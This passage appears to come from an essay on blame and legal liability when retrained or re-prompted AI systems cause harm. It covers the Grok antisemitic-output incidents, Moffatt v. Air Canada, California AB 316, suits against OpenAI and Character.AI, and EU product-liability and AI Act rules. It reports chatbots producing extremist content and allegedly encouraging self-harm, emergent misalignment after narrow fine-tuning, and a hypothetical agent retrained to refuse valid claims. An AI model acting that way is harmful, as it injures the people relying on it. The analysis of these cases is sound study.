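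Engineers wrote the Volkswagen software to cheat, so it had no earlier priorities to lose, and it could not question the ones it had. Nobody had reason to ask whether the software was excused, and the dispute was over which people to blame. Volkswagen's chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned and accepted responsibility as head of the company, but said he was not aware of any wrongdoing on his part. In Goetze's terms, he accepted vicarious responsibility and denied blame. Prosecutors later charged him, and he denied the charges. The head of the company's American business told Congress that a couple of software engineers had done it. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

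The chatbot Grok, developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, is closer to the claims agent because it runs on a language model. On 14 May 2025, it began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had got around its review process and made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It thus accepted that its controls had failed, but attributed the change to an employee it did not name.

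If that explanation is correct, nobody altered Grok's values, and the case resembles the *Instructed* version of the claims agent. The employee would be mainly to blame. But in February 2025, an xAI executive had already blamed an employee for changing the prompt without approval so that Grok would ignore sources that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Another unauthorized change was therefore easy to foresee, so xAI was probably negligent in May even if it did not want the change.

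On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said the next day that it had been too compliant with users and too eager to please. If so, the problem was a disposition of the system, and the users who provoked it share some of the blame. On 12 July, xAI apologized and said the cause was a software update that had reintroduced old instructions for 16 hours, not the underlying language model. These included instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering. xAI said they had led Grok to ignore its core values.

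On this account too, Grok's trained values stayed the same, and it acted against them because of its instructions. That would be close to Frankfurt's exception for someone who does wrong against his will, if Grok could be blamed at all. Outsiders could not easily check which explanation was right. The difference matters less for xAI's own blame. If xAI trained Grok to be too compliant, it could have tested how Grok responded to users who tried to provoke it. If old instructions told Grok to copy the tone of posts on a network where some users post extremist material, a test with such posts would probably have exposed the danger. xAI had promised stricter control of Grok's instructions only two months earlier, so it is a weak excuse that the old ones returned by accident.

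## Who is legally liable when a modified AI system causes harm?

Anyone suing over Grok's antisemitic posts would have to sue xAI or some other firm or person, because nobody can sue Grok. A defendant has to be a legal person, meaning something that can have its own rights and duties. AI systems don't qualify, but human beings do, and so do companies, since statutes allow them to own property, sign contracts and appear in court. The claims agent owns nothing, so even a judgment against it would not pay the injured patient's bills.

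She therefore needs to find someone who is liable, meaning legally obliged to compensate her. Liability is usually easier to establish than criminal guilt. Courts often hold people liable for carelessness, and sometimes hold firms liable even when they took all reasonable care. Any excuse the agent has is irrelevant, because the agent is not a party to the case.

Some American states have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws also deny personhood to animals and parts of nature, and were partly a response to campaigns for the legal rights of rivers and lakes. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025, HB 469, would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient and barring them from owning property, running companies or marrying. It will lapse unless the legislature passes it by the end of 2026. Such laws change little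 for now, since AI systems did not have legal personhood before.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Air Canada came close to arguing that its chatbot should be held responsible for itself. Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on the airline's website after losing a grandmother in November 2022, and it suggested that passengers could apply for a bereavement fare after booking. Staff later said that the airline's rules did not allow this. Moffatt claimed the $880 difference in price, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* (2024).

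To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its chatbot's information was misleading, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a loss. Air Canada replied that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Barry Sookman, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and in February 2024 it ordered Air Canada to pay about $812, including interest and fees.

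The decision is a weak precedent. Lenczner Slaght (2024), a Canadian law firm, notes that an employee represented the airline and that nobody seems to have given evidence about who designed the chatbot. The tribunal, rather than the airline, also spelled out the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. That argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a legal person, because employers are generally liable for what their employees carelessly tell customers, though employees are legal persons.

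### California's AB 316

California has since banned a similar defence. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not plead that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The Assembly approved the final text of the bill, AB 316, by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

The law creates no new duty to compensate anyone. The patient still has to prove her case, usually under the existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care (California Legislature analysis, 2025). Baker Botts, an American law firm, describes the ban as narrow but targeted. Defendants keep every other defence, and the statute specifically mentions evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, they may also present evidence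 that other people or firms were at fault.

The developer of the claims agent could therefore argue that the patient's illness would have injured her even with treatment. It could also argue that nobody could have foreseen what retraining would do. AB 316 allows this second argument, although it is close to the one the law bans, which is that the agent acted by itself.

Blaming another firm can also save a defendant money. Suppose the patient sues for negligence, and a jury assigns 70 per cent of the fault to a contractor that retrained the agent and 30 per cent to the original developer. The contractor is bankrupt. Under a 1986 California rule, the developer owes all of the patient's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only its share of the compensation for pain and suffering. If each kind of compensation comes to $100,000, she gets $130,000 instead of $200,000.

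### Lawsuits over how a model behaves

Americans injured by a defective product can often sue its maker under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. It is less clear whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI companion chatbots after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that the app's design had made him harmfully dependent on a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that her claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed.

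Under that test, the patient's complaint about the claims agent would concern a product, because she objects to how the developer trained it to rank costs and injuries. But the test comes from one trial judge's preliminary ruling, which does not bind other courts. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeal ruling is unlikely.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the alleged wrong is partly a change in a model's priorities. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their 16-year-old son Adam to kill himself. In an amended complaint that October, they alleged that OpenAI had once instructed the model to refuse to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024 instructed it to continue such conversations. They also allege that in February 2025, two months before Adam died, OpenAI removed suicide from its list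 of forbidden subjects and instructed the model only to take care. They allege that OpenAI did this to keep people using the product.

OpenAI denied liability in November 2025, when no court had yet ruled on the allegations. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards, and that his death resulted from misuse of the product. AB 316 does not affect these arguments about causation and misuse. Even if OpenAI changed its rules as the Raines allege, that would not by itself prove negligence, since a model that refuses to talk to someone in crisis may also do harm. The court would need to know why OpenAI made the change and how it tested the result.

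Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed that November. In one, Allan Brooks alleges that ChatGPT was a useful tool for more than two years, then changed without warning and drew him into delusions. If he can prove the change, the earlier version may help his case, because California courts often judge a design by whether a safer one was feasible. A company can hardly argue that a safer design was infeasible if it was selling one a few months before. The patient could make the same argument about the claims agent's old parameters.

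A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, an American insurer, is closer in subject to the claims agent, although it concerns a prediction program, nH Predict, and not a language model. Patients' families alleged in 2023 that the insurer had used the program to cut off care that doctors had recommended, despite knowing that it was usually wrong. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims because Medicare law overrides them, but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to continue. An insurer has promised to pay valid claims, so a patient can sue it for breaking that promise without showing that its software is defective.

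### Changed products in European law

European law deals with changed products more directly. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries that defective products cause, and it counts software as a product. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market from that day on.

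Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had adopted a law implementing the directive, while ten other states had published drafts. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in an October 2026 consultation that software and AI systems should also count as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

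Under the European Union directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect. The directive's recitals, its introductory explanatory paragraphs, add that defectiveness does not depend on fitness for use. A developer therefore cannot defend the claims agent by showing that it did what its training was meant to achieve. But the existence of a better version does not by itself prove a defect, so the old parameters would be weaker evidence for the patient than in California.

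Manufacturers of ordinary goods can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The directive removes this defence if the defect was caused by software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, or if it makes a modification itself or consents to someone else making it. According to the recitals, a manufacturer should also remain liable for harm from a product it designed with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour. This addresses much of Matthias's worry about machines that learn as far as compensation is concerned, if not blame.

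If someone makes a substantial modification outside the manufacturer's control and then puts the product on the market or into service, that person becomes liable as a manufacturer. Where product safety law does not define "substantial", the directive sets two conditions, and a modification has to meet both:

1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
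2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing one or increases the risk.

Neither condition mentions parameters, so a system prompt that told the claims agent to refuse expensive claims might meet both.

The directive does not cover lawsuits based on fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for these in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) explains that national law still governs fault-based lawsuits.

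### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for firms before and after they release AI systems. Most fall on the "provider", who develops a system or model, or has it developed, and markets it. Providers owe these duties, such as keeping documentation and assessing risks, to regulators. Being a provider does not in itself oblige a firm to compensate anyone.

For general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind most chatbots, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a modifier that cannot know or estimate the original model's training computation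 should instead use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose systemic risks, and a third of 10²³ for others. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) says a modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for its modification. Further training by the original provider never creates a new model, so that provider's existing duties continue.

This threshold is a poor guide to changes in values. Consider a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters that took 10²⁵ operations to train. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text. A contractor who fine-tunes the model with one pass over 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each therefore uses 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁶ = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the threshold is nearly two million times higher. Yet that many examples of insecure code were enough to cause emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Slaughter and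 May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the threshold as only indicative, so the Commission could in principle treat a smaller change as significant. But the underlying test mostly concerns a model's capabilities, and a model may become callous without becoming more capable.

A different rule applies to high-risk systems, which the Act defines by their use. Under the current text, shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a firm becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system.

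The original provider still has to help the new one, and amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 set out how. It must supply technical documentation and access for testing, and disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* (2026) notes that breaking this duty can now lead to fines. A developer that knew harmless fine-tuning tended to make its system callous would presumably have to disclose that. But the original provider owes no such help if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

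The amendments also delayed the rules on high-risk systems. According to the Council of the European Union (2026), these now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws regulate. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules for general-purpose models keep their original timetable. The list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment in health insurance, and decisions by public authorities about healthcare benefits. It does not clearly include a private insurer's decisions on claims, so these rules might not apply to the claims agent at all.

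### The claims agent in court

In the first case, the original developer retrains the agent and the patient lives in the EU, where the new directive applies. The table compares this case with ones in which other firms change the agent.

| Who changes the agent | Liable as a manufacturer under the directive? | Provider of a new general-purpose model? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains it | Yes, if the agent is defective | No, the model remains the same |
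| A contractor fine-tunes it on 6,000 examples | Yes, if it is defective and the change was substantial and outside the developer's control | No, the change is far below the threshold |
| The insurer rewrites the system prompt | Possibly, on the same conditions | No, this involves no training |

The developer cannot argue that the agent was safe when sold, because the developer also supplied the later change. Nor can it reduce what it owes the patient because the insurer asked for lower costs. The insurer might count as a manufacturer too, if it had the agent designed for it or put its own name on it. In that case the patient could claim the full amount from either firm, and the firms would have to settle between themselves who finally pays.

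The developer's best reply may be that the directive does not cover services as such, and that an insurance decision, not a product, caused the patient's injury. The patient would answer that the agent, which is software, made the decision. Courts could reasonably rule for either side. The directive also does not cover purely financial losses, so if she had borrowed money and had the treatment in time, she would have no injury to claim for and would have to sue the insurer under her contract.

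She would still have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused her injury, which is hard for someone who has never seen its training data. But if she presents a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as training records and the agent's working notes. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the agent was defective unless the developer proves otherwise.

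In the *Side effect* version, the developer might use another defence, which protects a manufacturer if the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant. The defence would be hard to prove now that emergent misalignment has been discovered. Member states may also exclude it for some kinds of product.

Suppose a contractor bought a well-behaved agent and retrained it to refuse valid claims. If the developer was not involved, the contractor is liable as a manufacturer, and the developer can argue that the agent was safe before the retraining. If the contractor used the developer's own fine-tuning service, the developer arguably consented to the modification. The modification would then be within the developer's control, and the developer could not argue in its defence that the defect arose later. A developer that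 only publishes its parameters for others to download is in a stronger position, though an open licence also gives a kind of consent. If it published them as free and open-source software outside any commercial activity, the directive does not apply to it.

The contractor and the developer might both be liable if the contractor wanted only lower hospital prices and the original model had a hidden tendency to become callous when anyone fine-tuned it. The contractor would be liable for the finished agent and the developer for a defective component. The developer could reply that the contractor's instructions or design caused the defect, but it would have to prove this.

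In California, AB 316 would prevent the developer, the contractor and the insurer from blaming the agent's autonomy. The patient would still have to show that at least one of them was careless, or persuade the court that the agent was a defective product. A developer that released a safe agent has a good defence in the contractor's case, unless it should have foreseen and prevented this kind of retraining. If the patient has insurance through an employer, she may also find it hard to sue the insurer, because federal law overrides many state claims over refused benefits in such plans and often limits patients to recovering the value of the benefit.

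### Proposals to let AI systems pay

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing any damage they caused. It also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems should not have legal personality. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue for giving some future systems the right to own property, make contracts and bring lawsuits. Their main aim is to give systems with their own goals a reason to cooperate with people, but a system that owned property could also pay damages.

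Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use such legal persons to avoid liability. A developer could give each claims agent $50,000 and leave it liable for its own decisions. A patient who lost $500,000 would then recover a tenth of that. The Parliament's proposal had a similar weakness, since it suggested that manufacturers, owners and users who paid into the fund might have only limited liability.

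The objection is strong if the agent's liability replaces the developer's, but weaker if both are liable. A patient who could sue both would lose nothing. She would gain only if the developer had no money or was not liable, and in those cases there are simpler ways to help her. The European Union directive allows member states to compensate victims through a fund, preferably one not financed by taxes, if the liable firms are insolvent or if nobody is liable under its rules. Such a fund does not require the agent to be a legal person, and firms that are liable still have to pay.

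If an AI system were a legal person with its own money, it could compensate the patient and then sue the developer to recover part of the payment, arguing that the developer had given it the priorities it acted on. A court would then have to decide whether retraining should reduce the system's share of liability. This question does not arise at present because only people and firms can share liability.
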